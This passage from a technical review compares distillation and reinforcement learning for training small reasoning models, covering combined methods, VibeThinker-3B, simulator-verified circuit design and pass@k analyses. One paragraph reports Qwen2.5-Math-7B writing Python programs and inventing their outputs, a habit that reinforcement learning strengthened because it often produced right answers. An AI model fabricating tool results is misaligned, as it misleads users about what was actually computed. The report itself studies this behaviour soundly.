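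The difficulty of the test can reverse the ranking. Javaheri and colleagues also compared two existing models that started from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. On their three easier tests, the model trained with DAPO averaged 93.6% and DeepSeek's distilled model averaged 91.4%. But on AIME 2024, the DAPO report gives 50%, well below the distilled model's 72.6%. Both models score near the maximum on the easier tests, and the token limit may also have hurt the distilled one. DAPO's 50% is close to the 47.0% that DeepSeek got from reinforcement learning on the same base model, so it is unlikely that DeepSeek simply did the reinforcement learning badly.

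The choice of questions matters too. A third 32-billion-parameter model, trained with reinforcement learning in SimpleRL-Zoo, averaged 85.1%, behind the distilled model. Javaheri and colleagues suspect that its questions were too easy, because it trained on the same ones as the 7-billion-parameter models. Mistral was much more selective, keeping only 38,000 of 501,000 maths problems. It sampled 16 solutions to each problem from an older model, dropped the problems that were too easy or too hard, and trained a 24-billion-parameter model on the rest. It then used this stronger model to grade the full collection again, to avoid losing hard problems that the older model could never solve.

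Javaheri and colleagues' comparison uses the same questions for both methods but gives reinforcement learning more computation, because the student makes many attempts at each question, whereas in distillation it reads one solution. They also tried distilling the smallest student with three or eight solutions per question, or with up to five passes through the data, but none of these versions reached the 48.5% that reinforcement learning achieved on GSM8K. DeepSeek's comparison is unequal in the other direction, because the distilled student benefits from all the computation that went into training R1.

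Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the only model for which distillation beat reinforcement learning, has an unusual habit of writing a Python program and then making up its output. The made-up output is correct surprisingly often. When asked for the square root of 10 × 15 × 24, the model made up the output 60.0, which was right. When asked how many ways there are to arrange the letters of "ELLIPSE", it allowed for the repeated E but not the repeated L, and answered 2,520 instead of 1,260. Reinforcement learning strengthened the habit because many of the model's correct answers came from it. Distillation removed it because the teacher's solutions contained no code. The ordinary Qwen2.5-7B rarely got answers right this way, and reinforcement learning removed the habit from that model.

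DeepSeek's result is good evidence that a developer with access to a much stronger reasoning model should distil from it, but it is little evidence about which training method is better in itself. Javaheri and colleagues come closer to testing that question, and their results favour reinforcement learning when the teacher is only slightly better than the student could become and short answers are enough. Mistral's result suggests that a company with a well-tuned reinforcement learning system can reach about the same average score with either method, at least for a model with 24 billion parameters.

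The same pattern appears when the distillation is on-policy. In *Reward-Aligned Distillation*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) distilled one 30-billion-parameter teacher into two Qwen3 students. The teacher averaged 65.2% on six competition maths tests. The 1.7-billion-parameter student started at 13.4% and reached 31.1% with on-policy distillation and 24.5% with GRPO. The 4-billion-parameter student started much closer to the teacher, at 52.4%, and reached only 53.1% with distillation but 57.3% with GRPO.

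### Distillation first, then reinforcement learning

Developers can combine the two methods. Javaheri and colleagues applied reinforcement learning after distillation to five of their models, and all five did better than with either method alone. The gain over reinforcement learning alone was at most 1.3 points for the Qwen models, too small to rely on from single runs. It was 6.2 points for Llama 3.2 and 6.8 for Gemma, which were the weakest models to begin with.

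Other experiments also found gains from applying reinforcement learning after distillation. Mistral fine-tuned a model on R1's traces and then applied reinforcement learning, which added more than 10 points on AIME 2025 and 5 on LiveCodeBench. Chen and Pang (2026), in *Residual Advantage*, trained the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model with an 8-billion-parameter teacher. The model averaged 27.5% on three maths tests after on-policy distillation alone and 25.7% after REINFORCE++, a relative of GRPO, alone. With the same training budget, distillation followed by REINFORCE++ raised the average to 28.4%.

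This is probably because the two methods improve different things. Javaheri and colleagues drew 256 answers per question from three of their models and calculated pass@k for k up to 128. Reinforcement learning raised pass@1 more, while distillation raised pass@k more when k was large. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter R1 student had a higher pass@k than its base model at every k. Distillation lets the student solve more problems at least occasionally, which produces more of the mixed groups that GRPO needs, and reinforcement learning then makes those successes frequent.

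### Mode-covering and mode-seeking losses

Javaheri and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the loss functions. Training on a teacher's written solutions approximately minimises forward KL, which favours a student that covers all the teacher's methods, even if it makes more mistakes. This kind of loss is called mode-covering, where a mode is a region of high probability, such as one way of solving a problem. It tends to improve pass@k but worsen pass@1.

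Reinforcement learning resembles minimising reverse KL, which is mode-seeking. To see why, imagine a teacher T that gives each answer x a probability proportional to exp(r(x)/β), where r(x) is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. When β is small, almost all of T's probability is on correct answers, spread evenly. For a student with probabilities p, the reverse KL is

KL(p‖T) = −E[r]/β − H(p) + constant

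where E[r] is the student's average reward and H(p) is its entropy, which measures how varied its answers are. Multiplying by −β shows that minimising this quantity is the same as maximising E[r] + βH(p). In other words, reinforcement learning with a bonus for variety is equivalent to mode-seeking distillation from a perfect teacher. A student can do well on this objective with just one reliable method per problem, and it has little reason to keep rare ones alive.

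This explanation of the pass@k results has limits, and Javaheri and colleagues themselves call it speculative. GRPO often has no bonus for variety. More importantly, a student that could match the perfect teacher exactly would end up with the same probabilities under either loss. So if reinforcement learning narrows a model's range, part of the cause must be the model's limited capacity or the training itself, in which rare solutions seldom turn up. The source of the information also matters. On-policy distillation minimises reverse KL too, yet in *Solving Without Stopping* it increased the number of AIME 2026 problems that the largest student solved at least once.

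### Joining the teacher and the verifier

Some methods use both signals in the same update. The simplest adds GRPO's objective to that of on-policy distillation, but this hardly helps. *Verifiable On-Policy Distillation* (Shi, Ermon and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 64.71% for distillation alone and 64.75% for the combined objective with a 4-billion-parameter student, and 50.88% and 50.97% with a 1.7-billion-parameter student.

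One problem is that the teacher's scores can conflict with the verifier's. In the apple problem, the teacher gives the 43 in 23 + 20 = 43 a high score, although the attempt later fails. *Reward-Aligned Reweighting for On-Policy Distillation* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that moving a student's next-token probabilities towards the teacher's can lower the student's success rate, because the student has to finish the solution by itself.

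Suppose a student model succeeds 50% of the time with a simple method and 20% of the time with an elegant one. It uses the simple method in 70% of its attempts and the elegant one in the rest, so its overall success rate is 41%. If the teacher uses the elegant method 90% of the time and the student copies that proportion without getting better at the method, the student's success rate falls to 23%.

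Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward*, remove such conflicts with a simple rule. Their method, OPDVR, works as follows:

1. The student writes an attempt.
2. The verifier judges whether the final answer is correct.
3. The teacher scores each token with the usual log q − log p, where q is the teacher's probability for the token and p is the student's.
4. If the attempt is correct, the algorithm keeps the positive scores and sets the negative ones to zero. If the attempt is wrong, it keeps the negative scores and sets the positive ones to zero.
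5. The update uses the remaining scores as advantages.

The advantage is max(0, log q − log p) in a correct attempt and min(0, log q − log p) in a wrong one, so the verifier determines the direction of every change and the teacher determines its size. In the failed apple attempt, the plus sign keeps its score of −1.79, while a positive score for the 43 becomes zero. In a correct attempt, the minus sign keeps its +0.92. If the student gave some other token in that attempt a higher probability than the teacher did, the update no longer lowers the student's probability for that token.

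The rule removed about 40% to 50% of the token scores in Lin and colleagues' experiments. To check that the choice of tokens mattered, they reversed the rule, keeping only the scores it would normally remove. The 4-billion-parameter student then averaged 44.6% on six maths tests, compared with 47.8% for plain distillation and 49.1% for OPDVR. The student had started at 42.0%, so even the reversed rule helped a little.

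Lin and colleagues also made a version that uses the sign of GRPO's advantage in place of the verdict. The two always agree in groups with mixed verdicts, so this version differs only in learning nothing from groups with identical verdicts. It averaged 49.4% in a separate experiment, compared with 48.4% for plain distillation and 44.8% for GRPO.

VOPD, the method of Shi and colleagues, changes the target that the student imitates. The student writes several attempts at a problem. For each one, the algorithm calculates how much more probable the attempt is under the teacher than under a frozen copy of the original student. It then calculates the correlation c between these values and the verifier's verdicts. The new target for each token is proportional to

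q^(1 + λc) / s^(λc)

where q is the teacher's probability, s is the frozen student's and λ is 0.25. If the teacher tends to favour the correct attempts, c is positive and the target goes beyond the teacher, further away from the original student. For a step where the original student gives the plus sign 60% and the teacher gives it 10%, a correlation of 1 lowers the target to about 5%. A correlation of −1 raises it to about 18%.

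The correlation is undefined when all the attempts get the same verdict, which happened in about 65% of groups of four. In those groups, VOPD goes beyond the teacher by a fixed amount, so the verifier has no influence on most problems. An older method, ExOPD, uses a fixed amount for every problem and averaged 65.3% with the 4-billion-parameter student, compared with 66.4% for VOPD. The verifier therefore accounts for about 1.1 points of VOPD's 1.7-point gain over plain distillation. With the smaller student, it accounts for about 1.0 of 2.4 points.

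Reward-Aligned Distillation estimates which of the teacher's scores will help the student. It first makes a trial update to a temporary copy of the student. The copy attempts some problems, and the verifier's results show which parameter changes would raise the reward. The algorithm uses this information to give each token's teacher score a weight, usually between −1 and 1, before it makes the real update. A negative weight moves the student away from what the teacher favors. When Chen and colleagues shuffled the weights among the tokens of each attempt, the 1.7-billion-parameter student's average on four tests fell from 32.7% to 6.4%, which was lower than before training.

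Chen and Pang's Residual Advantage is the closest to ordinary reinforcement learning. GRPO still sets each attempt's average advantage, and the teacher only moves credit between the attempt's tokens. The table shows average maths scores for all four methods. The studies used different tests, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

| Method | Student | Before | GRPO | Plain on-policy distillation | Combined | Teacher |
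|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPDVR | 1.7 billion | 17.3% | – | 20.9% | 22.8% | 30.9% |
| OPDVR | 4 billion | 42.0% | – | 47.8% | 49.1% | 50.4% |
| VOPD | 1.7 billion | 31.0% | – | 50.9% | 53.3% | 64.2% |
| VOPD | 4 billion | 36.0% | – | 64.7% | 66.4% | 64.2% |
| Reward-Aligned Distillation | 1.7 billion | 13.4% | 24.5% | 31.1% | 39.1% | 65.2% |
| Reward-Aligned Distillation | 4 billion | 52.4% | 57.3% | 53.1% | 59.8% | 65.2% |
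| Residual Advantage | 1.7 billion | 13.5% | 27.5% | 27.5% | 29.9% | 44.0% |
| Residual Advantage | 4 billion | 21.3% | 35.8% | 34.6% | 37.6% | 44.0% |

All the combined methods beat plain distillation, typically by 1 to 3 points. Xu and colleagues report gains of 3.5 and 2.4 points for a method that gives more weight to teacher scores that agree with the verdict. Reward-Aligned Distillation has the largest gains, 8.0 and 6.7 points, but for the 4-billion-parameter student the fairer comparison is with GRPO, which it beat by 2.5 points. Training that student with Reward-Aligned Distillation took 27 hours, compared with 12 for plain distillation and 15 for GRPO. Chen and Pang's results are the most reliable of these because they average three training runs.

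### Can the student pass its teacher?

Only one student in these experiments passed its teacher on average, and that teacher was no larger than the student. The 4-billion-parameter student trained with VOPD scored 66.4%, while its teacher, the same model after reinforcement learning, scored 64.2%. Plain distillation also took the student past the teacher, to 64.7%, so the verifier can't be the only reason. OPDVR's 4-billion-parameter student also had a teacher of its own size. It passed the teacher on AIME 2024, by 36.9% to 36.0%, but not on average.

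The methods differ in whether they allow the student to surpass its teacher. Under OPDVR, every score is zero once the student's probabilities match the teacher's, so training stops there even if the answers are wrong. However, OPDVR doesn't pull the student back toward the teacher when the student is more confident in a correct attempt. VOPD can set a target beyond the teacher, but only along the line from the original student through the teacher. With Residual Advantage, the teacher's influence disappears when the two models agree, and ordinary GRPO continues. This gives the student the clearest way to surpass its teacher, but neither of Chen and Pang's students did so.

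### Choosing a method

A developer should usually start with distillation if the teacher solves many problems that the student can't and that reinforcement learning alone probably wouldn't teach it. Written traces are enough if the teacher's token probabilities are unavailable. If the probabilities are available, on-policy distillation can follow. Reinforcement learning is worth adding afterwards if the problems have checkable answers and the budget allows it, as Mistral's gains from it after training on R1's traces suggest. The student also needs a token limit high enough for the traces it has learned to write.

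When the teacher is only slightly better than the student, most of the improvement should come from reinforcement learning. Distillation can still be a useful first step for a base model that rarely succeeds, as it was for Llama 3.2 and Gemma, but plain distillation may add almost nothing to a student that is already capable. A combined method is reasonable if the developer can get the teacher's token probabilities, though the extra gain will probably be a few points.

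Reinforcement learning can work without a teacher as long as the base model sometimes solves the training problems. If it almost never does, the developer needs easier problems, a better prompt or more pretraining on relevant text before reinforcement learning can help. The trained model can then teach a fresh copy of the base model, but this is mainly a way to transfer the skill with little compute. When Javaheri and colleagues trained copies of Qwen2.5 models this way on written solutions, the copies scored 1 to 2 points below the models that had taught them.

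## What a small trained model can do and where it falls behind

The Chinese company Sina Weibo released VibeThinker-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, in June 2026. The company combined distillation and reinforcement learning in one long training process. The model scores about as well as one more than 200 times its size on competition maths, but clearly worse on science questions that require a lot of factual knowledge.

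### How Weibo trained VibeThinker-3B

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VibeThinker-3B*, started from Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a base model specialised in programming, and trained it in five stages:

1. The student trained on several different teacher traces per problem, covering maths, programming, science, chat and instructions.
2. It then trained only on long traces for hard problems. Weibo dropped traces of under 5,000 tokens, as well as problems that its earlier model, VibeThinker-1.5B, solved in more than two of eight attempts.
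3. Reinforcement learning with a verifier followed, first on maths, then on programming and then on science.
4. The models saved after each part of stage 3 wrote solutions, and Weibo fine-tuned a single model on the correct ones.
5. A final round of reinforcement learning taught the model to follow instructions.

Developers usually keep the fine-tuned copy with the best pass@1. Weibo instead saved copies throughout stages 1 and 2, chose the one with the best pass@k in each subject, and merged the parameters of the chosen copies. *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that the merge was a plain average for the earlier model. Starting from a more varied model is meant to give reinforcement learning more solutions to strengthen.

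Stage 3 uses MGPO (MaxEnt-guided policy optimization), a version of GRPO that gives the most weight to problems the model solves about half the time. It multiplies every advantage in a group by

w = exp(−γD), with D = p log(p/0.5) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/0.5)

where p is the share of correct rollouts in the group and γ sets how sharply the weight falls. D is 0 when p is 0.5 and grows towards either extreme. With γ = 1, the weight is 1 for a group with four correct rollouts out of eight and 0.73 for a group with one.

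Under plain GRPO, a group of eight with one success gives an update 66% as large as a group with four. The MGPO weight lowers that to 48%, close to the 44% of Dr. GRPO. Like Dr. GRPO, MGPO therefore learns more slowly from hard problems than plain GRPO, but is less affected when the only answer the verifier accepts is wrong.

The maths training ends with a phase that shortens answers. It changes the rewards of correct rollouts only:

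r′ = 1 + 0.2 × (s − mean) / (largest distance from the mean)

where s is 1 divided by the rollout's length, and the mean is over the correct rollouts. If three correct rollouts have 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000 tokens, their rewards become 1.20, 0.96 and 0.84. The changes add up to zero, and a long correct answer still earns far more than a wrong one. *VibeThinker-3B* doesn't report how much shorter the answers became.

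Weibo had trained its earlier model with a token limit that started low and rose in steps, which saved computation. But a low starting limit taught the 3-billion-parameter model to cut its reasoning short, and raising the limit later didn't fully correct this. Weibo therefore used a limit of 64,000 tokens throughout training.

In stage 4, Weibo preferred correct traces whose tokens had fairly low probability, on average, under the student model, but left out the most extreme ones. This fits Yang and colleagues' findings on which traces work best for training.

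We can't tell which of these steps mattered most because, as Raschka points out in *VibeThinker-3B and the Strength of Post-Training*, Weibo didn't test the effect of each stage separately. Raschka also notes that Weibo didn't disclose the total cost. (The 1.5-billion-parameter model cost about $7,800 in GPU time.) In a discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the developers wrote that their data came from public datasets. They were considering releasing their data recipes and training code, but had no fixed date.

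### Results beside much larger models

The table shows a selection of the scores in *VibeThinker-3B*. OJBench is a set of competition programming problems.

| Model | Parameters | AIME 2026 | LiveCodeBench v6 | OJBench | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VibeThinker-3B | 3 billion | 94.3% | 80.2% | 38.6% | 70.2% | 93.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 billion | 84.0% | 62.0% | 23.5% | 76.2% | 89.8% |
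| OpenReasoning-Nemotron | 7 billion | 80.2% | 64.9% | 25.9% | 61.1% | 44.0% |
| Gemma 4 | 12 billion | 77.5% | 72.0% | – | 78.8% | 88.4% |
| GPT-OSS | 120 billion | 93.2% | 81.9% | 41.5% | 80.1% | 89.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 94.2% | 80.8% | 48.4% | 82.4% | 92.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 93.3% | 85.0% | 54.7% | 87.6% | 93.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | undisclosed | 91.7% | 87.4% | 58.8% | 91.9% | – |

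On AIME 2026, VibeThinker-3B and the four largest models score within one problem of each other, so this test can no longer distinguish them. In programming, VibeThinker-3B nearly matches DeepSeek V3.2 on LiveCodeBench, but on OJBench it trails DeepSeek V3.2 by 10 points and Gemini 3 Pro by 20.

Weibo also tested the model on LeetCode programming contests held between late April and the end of May 2026, just before the release. The model made four attempts at each of 32 problems, and 123 of the 128 programs (96.1%) passed all the hidden tests, compared with 95.3% for GPT-5.2 and 86.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. Four of the five failures came in one contest where seven of the other 13 models also passed exactly 12 of 16 attempts, which suggests that all eight failed the same hard problem. This is good evidence that the model can solve new contest problems, though 32 problems are too few to rank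 models that differ by a few points.

Most of the other models' scores come from their developers or from public leaderboards, and Raschka notes that nobody ran all the models under the same conditions. He also reports that Weibo did not train VibeThinker-3B to call tools or to work as a programming agent, so its contest results are little evidence of how well it would do those tasks.

The only outside test found was small, and its results were much less favourable. A Hugging Face user gave the model 80 of the easier puzzles from ZebraLogic, a set of logic-grid puzzles, and asked for answers in a strict data format. It got 54 right on the first try. After retries for badly formatted answers, its accuracy was at most 85%, similar to that of a compressed version of Qwen3.5-4B. The format caused some of the failures, so the first-try score understates the model's reasoning. Even so, given its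 maths scores, the model should have done better on small logic puzzles.

### Does reasoning need fewer parameters than knowledge?

To explain these results, Xu, Liu and colleagues propose the parametric compression-coverage hypothesis. Reasoning on checkable problems relies on a limited set of reusable skills, such as searching, checking constraints and correcting errors, and these might fit into few parameters. General knowledge consists of a huge number of separate facts, and storing more of them takes more parameters.

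VibeThinker-3B's shortfall on GPQA-Diamond fits this idea but is weak evidence for it. Qwen3.5-4B is only slightly larger but scores 6 points higher, and it also beats the 75.0% of GLM-4.5-Air, which has 106 billion parameters. The previous generation's Qwen3-4B-Thinking scored 65.8%, so better training added about 10 points at the same size. VibeThinker-3B's base model specialised in programming and may have been trained on less scientific text. Still, the large open models in Weibo's comparison with leading systems all score at least 80%, which neither VibeThinker-3B nor Qwen3.5-4B reaches.

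GPQA-Diamond is also an awkward test of the hypothesis because its questions require both facts and reasoning. Tests of plain recall separate the two better. In the Ministral 3 family, going from 3 to 14 billion parameters added about twice as many points on TriviaQA as on MATH. Those models were trained similarly, so this result supports the hypothesis better than anything in Weibo's own tables, though points on different tests aren't strictly comparable.

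Weibo's method for using extra computation at test time gives more evidence of where a small model falls behind. The model writes 32 solutions to a problem, picks out five key claims from each, and judges whether each claim is true. A solution's weight is the share of its claims that the model accepts, raised to the fifth power, so one rejected claim lowers the weight from 1 to 0.33. The method then chooses the answer with the highest total weight. This raised the AIME 2026 score from 94.3% to 97.1% and the GPQA-Diamond score from 70.2% to 72.9%, which removed about half of the remaining errors on AIME but only 9% of those on GPQA-Diamond. More checking can catch a slip in reasoning but can't supply a fact the model never learned. The difference from GPQA-Diamond is smaller on IMO-AnswerBench, a set of olympiad-level maths problems, where the method removed 18% of the errors.

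The earlier VibeThinker-1.5B started from the same base model as DeepSeek's smallest R1 student, but scored 80.3% on AIME 2024, compared with the student's 28.9% and slightly above R1. So a small model's low maths score may reflect its training rather than a limit set by its size. On the science questions in GPQA-Diamond, VibeThinker-1.5B scored only 46.7%, compared with 71.5% for R1. However, *Tiny Model, Big Logic* describes reinforcement learning on maths and programming only, so the model had less chance to improve at science.

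The evidence supports a modest version of the hypothesis. Small models can get much closer to large ones in contest maths than in factual recall, but nobody has shown how many parameters either ability needs. Better training keeps improving both at a given model size.

### Transfer to other tasks

Training mostly on maths can improve science scores if the dataset is large enough. In *Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) trained Microsoft's 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-4-Mini on about 10 million R1 rollouts, mostly in maths, and then on a harder selection of them. They followed this with preference training, which teaches a model to prefer a correct attempt to a failed one at the same problem, and then reinforcement learning. In separate runs, they fine-tuned the model only on the small s1 and LIMO datasets, which had worked for 32-billion-parameter models.

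| Training | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 71.8% | 36.9% |
| LIMO only | 6.7% | 57.8% | 24.8% |
| s1 only | 3.0% | 47.0% | 26.3% |
| Large-scale distillation | 43.3% | 89.3% | 48.3% |
| + preference training | 50.0% | 93.6% | 49.0% |
| + reinforcement learning | 57.5% | 94.6% | 52.0% |

The model's GPQA-Diamond score rose by 15 points over the full training process, with 11 of them coming from distillation. Reinforcement learning added 3 points, or about six questions. Since the model gained no parameters and its training data included little science, much of the improvement probably came from better use of knowledge it already had.

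The two small datasets lowered all three scores and left GPQA-Diamond at about the level of random guessing. Maths got worse along with science, so the decline in science wasn't a side effect of improving at maths. This matches earlier evidence that training on a few long traces can damage a small student model.

### Forgetting and instruction following

Reinforcement learning can also make a model forget, though one might expect it to do so less than fine-tuning on a teacher's text, because it only changes the probabilities of things the model already writes. Weibo trained on maths, programming and science in turn, and Raschka explains stage 4 as a response to the risk that training on one subject would erase useful behaviour learned from the previous one. To compare the two methods fairly, one would train a copy of the same model with each until both copies reached the same maths score,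 then test them on unrelated tasks.

Some reasoning models follow instructions poorly. OpenReasoning-Nemotron, which NVIDIA produced by distillation, solves 80.2% of AIME 2026 problems but scores 44.0% on IFEval, a test of instruction following. Xiaomi's 7-billion-parameter MiMo, trained with reinforcement learning, scores 59.7% on IFEval. *VibeThinker-3B* doesn't give either model's score before reasoning training, so these figures don't show how much their instruction following declined.

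Small trained models can still follow instructions well. Qwen3.5-4B scores 89.8% on IFEval and VibeThinker-3B scores 93.4%. Weibo trained VibeThinker-3B directly for this skill in the last stage, using programs to check format, order, number of items and keywords, and reward models to judge open-ended replies. IFEval tests very similar requirements, so a high score is unsurprising. VibeThinker-3B also scored 74.5% on IFBench, another instruction-following test, compared with 59.2% for Qwen3.5-4B. Weibo reports no score from before this stage, so it is unclear whether the stage restored an ability lost earlier in training or added a new one.

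Weibo's tests also don't measure plain factual recall or whether the model refuses harmful requests, so training could have made either worse without affecting any of the published scores.

### A circuit simulator as verifier

Small models can also compete with large ones on a narrow task if a simulator can check their work. *SLIC* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 to adjust amplifier circuits. Chipmakers often can't send the secret details of their manufacturing processes to an outside AI service, so a model that runs locally has a clear advantage.

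The model receives a circuit, the simulator's latest measurements, and targets for gain (how much the circuit amplifies a signal), power use, bandwidth and stability. It proposes changes to component sizes, the simulator measures the new circuit, and the cycle repeats up to eight times. An attempt succeeds if a working circuit meets all four targets within 5%.

The developers first fine-tuned the model on attempts by DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The developers had no ready-made targets for these attempts, so they used the best result each one reached as its target. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning. At every turn, the model proposed several changes to the same circuit, the simulator tested them all, and GRPO compared the results. One of the changed circuits became the starting point for the next turn.

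A circuit can use very little power by failing to amplify anything, so such circuits earned no reward for low power. Successful designs earned a larger bonus the further they beat their targets, so the model could learn even from a group in which every design succeeded.

| Model or method | Success, circuit types used in training | Success, new circuit types |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, untrained | 2.3% | 4.4% |
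| After fine-tuning | 26.5% | 19.9% |
| After reinforcement learning | 87.1% | 70.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (763 billion) | 38.6% | 26.7% |
| Numerical search without a language model | 61.6% | 31.8% |
| GPT-6-Astra | 90.6% | 86.2% |

The student far surpassed its teacher because the simulator could reward designs that were better than the teacher's, which the teacher could not do. OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra, which had no special training for the task, was slightly better than the student on familiar types of circuit and much better on new ones. But when the models had only four turns, the student did better on familiar types, at 74.9% to 67.1%.

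Choosing the next starting circuit at random worked much better than always taking the best one, which gave 66.5% on familiar types and 43.9% on new ones. This is probably because a student that always continues from the best circuit gets little practice recovering from a bad change.

The choice of base model mattered more than its size. With the same training, Qwen3-8B, an older model with twice as many parameters, reached only 39.8% on familiar types. Success also depended on the simulator. When a commercial model of a chip manufacturing process replaced the public one used in training, the student's success rate fell from 86.9% to 55.8% on a sample of familiar types, and from 70.6% to 49.9% on new ones. Part of the drop may come from the targets, which the developers had chosen using the public model and which may be harder to meet on the commercial process.

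### A search engine for missing facts

A small model can look up facts that it can't store. *OPDSearch+* (Ye, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes training the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia up to four times. They measure the share of answers that exactly match the reference, averaged over seven question sets. According to earlier work they cite, a model of this size scored 13.4% from memory and 27.0% when given search results with the question.

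In the first stage of training, the student searched and answered by itself, and an ordinary 14-billion-parameter model scored the tokens the student wrote but not the passages it retrieved. In the second stage, GRPO trained the student with a reward weighted 90% on a correct answer and 10% on the right format.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 35.2% |
| On-policy distillation only | 36.6% |
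| Both at the same time | 36.6% |
| Teacher's written solutions, then reinforcement learning | 41.9% |
| On-policy distillation, then reinforcement learning | 44.0% |
| Teacher, without extra training | 39.9% |

Almost all of the advantage over reinforcement learning alone came from questions that require combining several facts. The average on those questions rose from 23.1% to 38.1%, while the average on single-fact questions barely changed. The teacher was already better at breaking a question into parts, a skill the student would otherwise have had to learn from rare successes.

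Reinforcement learning can score higher than 35.2%. GiGPO, an earlier reinforcement learning method, averaged 42.1% with a model of the same size. But a set of only 125 questions raises GiGPO's average considerably. Without that set, GiGPO averages 38.4% and OPDSearch+ averages 43.8%.

The distillation stage used forward KL instead of the usual reverse KL. Forward KL raises the log-probability of each token the student wrote, weighted by the teacher's probability divided by the student's and capped at 10. In the apple problem, the plus sign would get a weight of 0.17 and the minus sign 2.5. Three of the four reverse-KL versions broke down in training, but Ye and colleagues tested them all with the same settings and acknowledge that separate tuning might have prevented some failures.

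Training a model for search may weaken it at other tasks. *Cross-Domain Hybrid OPD for Generalizable Search Agents* (2026) calls this loss of general ability an "alignment tax" and proposes a form of distillation to reduce it. The tests of OPDSearch+ covered only question answering, so they can't show whether its student lost general ability.

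## Whether training adds abilities or makes existing ones reliable

A model's pass@1 can rise because it solves problems it couldn't solve before or because it solves the same problems more often. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, a 2025 paper by Yue and colleagues, argues that reinforcement learning with a verifier only makes a model more likely to solve problems it could already solve. Trained models solve more problems than their base models when each gets one attempt per problem, but the base models catch up or overtake them when both get many attempts. But the paper argues that distillation can add solutions the base model didn't have.

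### How the curves cross

Yue and colleagues compared four base models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 at 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, with versions trained by GRPO, mostly taken from the SimpleRL-Zoo experiments. On six maths benchmarks, they drew 1,024 attempts per problem for AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 and usually 128 for the others. The trained models solved more problems when allowed only a few attempts at each, but the base models caught up once the number of attempts reached the tens or hundreds. The same happened with programming models of 7 and 14 billion parameters and a 7-billion-parameter model that takes images as input, although those models had some fine-tuning before reinforcement learning.

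On Minerva, a set of university-level maths and science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at k = 128. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained version solved 19, all among those 23. On about 50 consecutive LiveCodeBench problems, a trained 7-billion-parameter model failed four that its starting model had solved and solved one that its starting model had not.

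A model can improve on average and still do worse when allowed many attempts at each problem. Suppose a base model solves problem A 30% of the time and problem B 5% of the time. After training, it solves A 90% of the time and never solves B. The table shows the average pass@k over the two problems.

| Attempts (k) | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.5% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 47.3% | 50.0% |
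| 5 | 52.9% | 50.0% |
| 16 | 77.8% | 50.0% |
| 64 | 98.1% | 50.0% |

The trained model almost always solves A within a few attempts, so more attempts don't help it. The base model keeps improving with more attempts because it occasionally solves B, and it overtakes the trained model at the fifth attempt.

Real curves usually cross later, and the gap after they cross is smaller. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen3 base models with GRPO and tested them on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025.

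| Attempts (k) | 4 billion, base | 4 billion, trained | 8 billion, base | 8 billion, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.8% | 28.3% |
| 4 | 20.8% | 29.6% | 27.3% | 42.6% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 38.6% | 50.1% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 50.2% | 57.4% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 68.3% | 66.8% |

At k = 256, the base and trained models score about the same. The differences of 0.2 and 1.5 points amount to less than two problems.

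There is less evidence about distillation. It comes mainly from DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter R1 student, the only distilled model that Yue and colleagues tested, and from Javaheri and colleagues' pass@k curves.

### Why rare solutions disappear

GRPO gets no training signal from a group in which every rollout fails, so it rarely reinforces a correct solution that turns up in only 1% of attempts.

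That explains why the solution doesn't become more common, but not why it would disappear. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) suggests that the loss comes from training on other problems. The model uses the same parameters for every problem, so an update that strengthens a method on easy problems also changes what the model does on hard ones. If the rare solution becomes less likely before it has turned up in a rollout, later training is even less likely to find it. With unlimited rollouts, the reward would raise the probability of any correct solution, however rare. Zhou's theory assumes, for simplicity, that each problem has one correct and one incorrect kind of solution.

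Reinforcement learning can also favor one correct method over another. If a model uses one valid method in 40% of its attempts and another in 1%, the common method earns rewards far more often. The model can lose the rare method without any fall in pass@1.

Yue and colleagues raised a trained model's sampling temperature until its token choices were about as varied as the base model's. The trained model's pass@k improved slightly, but the base model still did better at large k.

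### Lucky guesses

One objection is that a large k rewards guessing, because a model with hundreds of attempts can reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. Wen and colleagues (2025) therefore argue that an attempt should count only if its reasoning is correct as well as its answer. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites this work as evidence that reinforcement learning encourages correct reasoning.

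The objection is serious for AIME. A program guessing at random among the 1,000 possible answers would solve 23% of the problems in 256 tries and 64% in 1,024. On a set of 30 problems, 64% is about 19, as many as the trained 7-billion-parameter model solved. Models don't guess evenly, so their guesses may solve more or fewer problems than this, but the number of AIME problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts is by itself weak evidence about reasoning.

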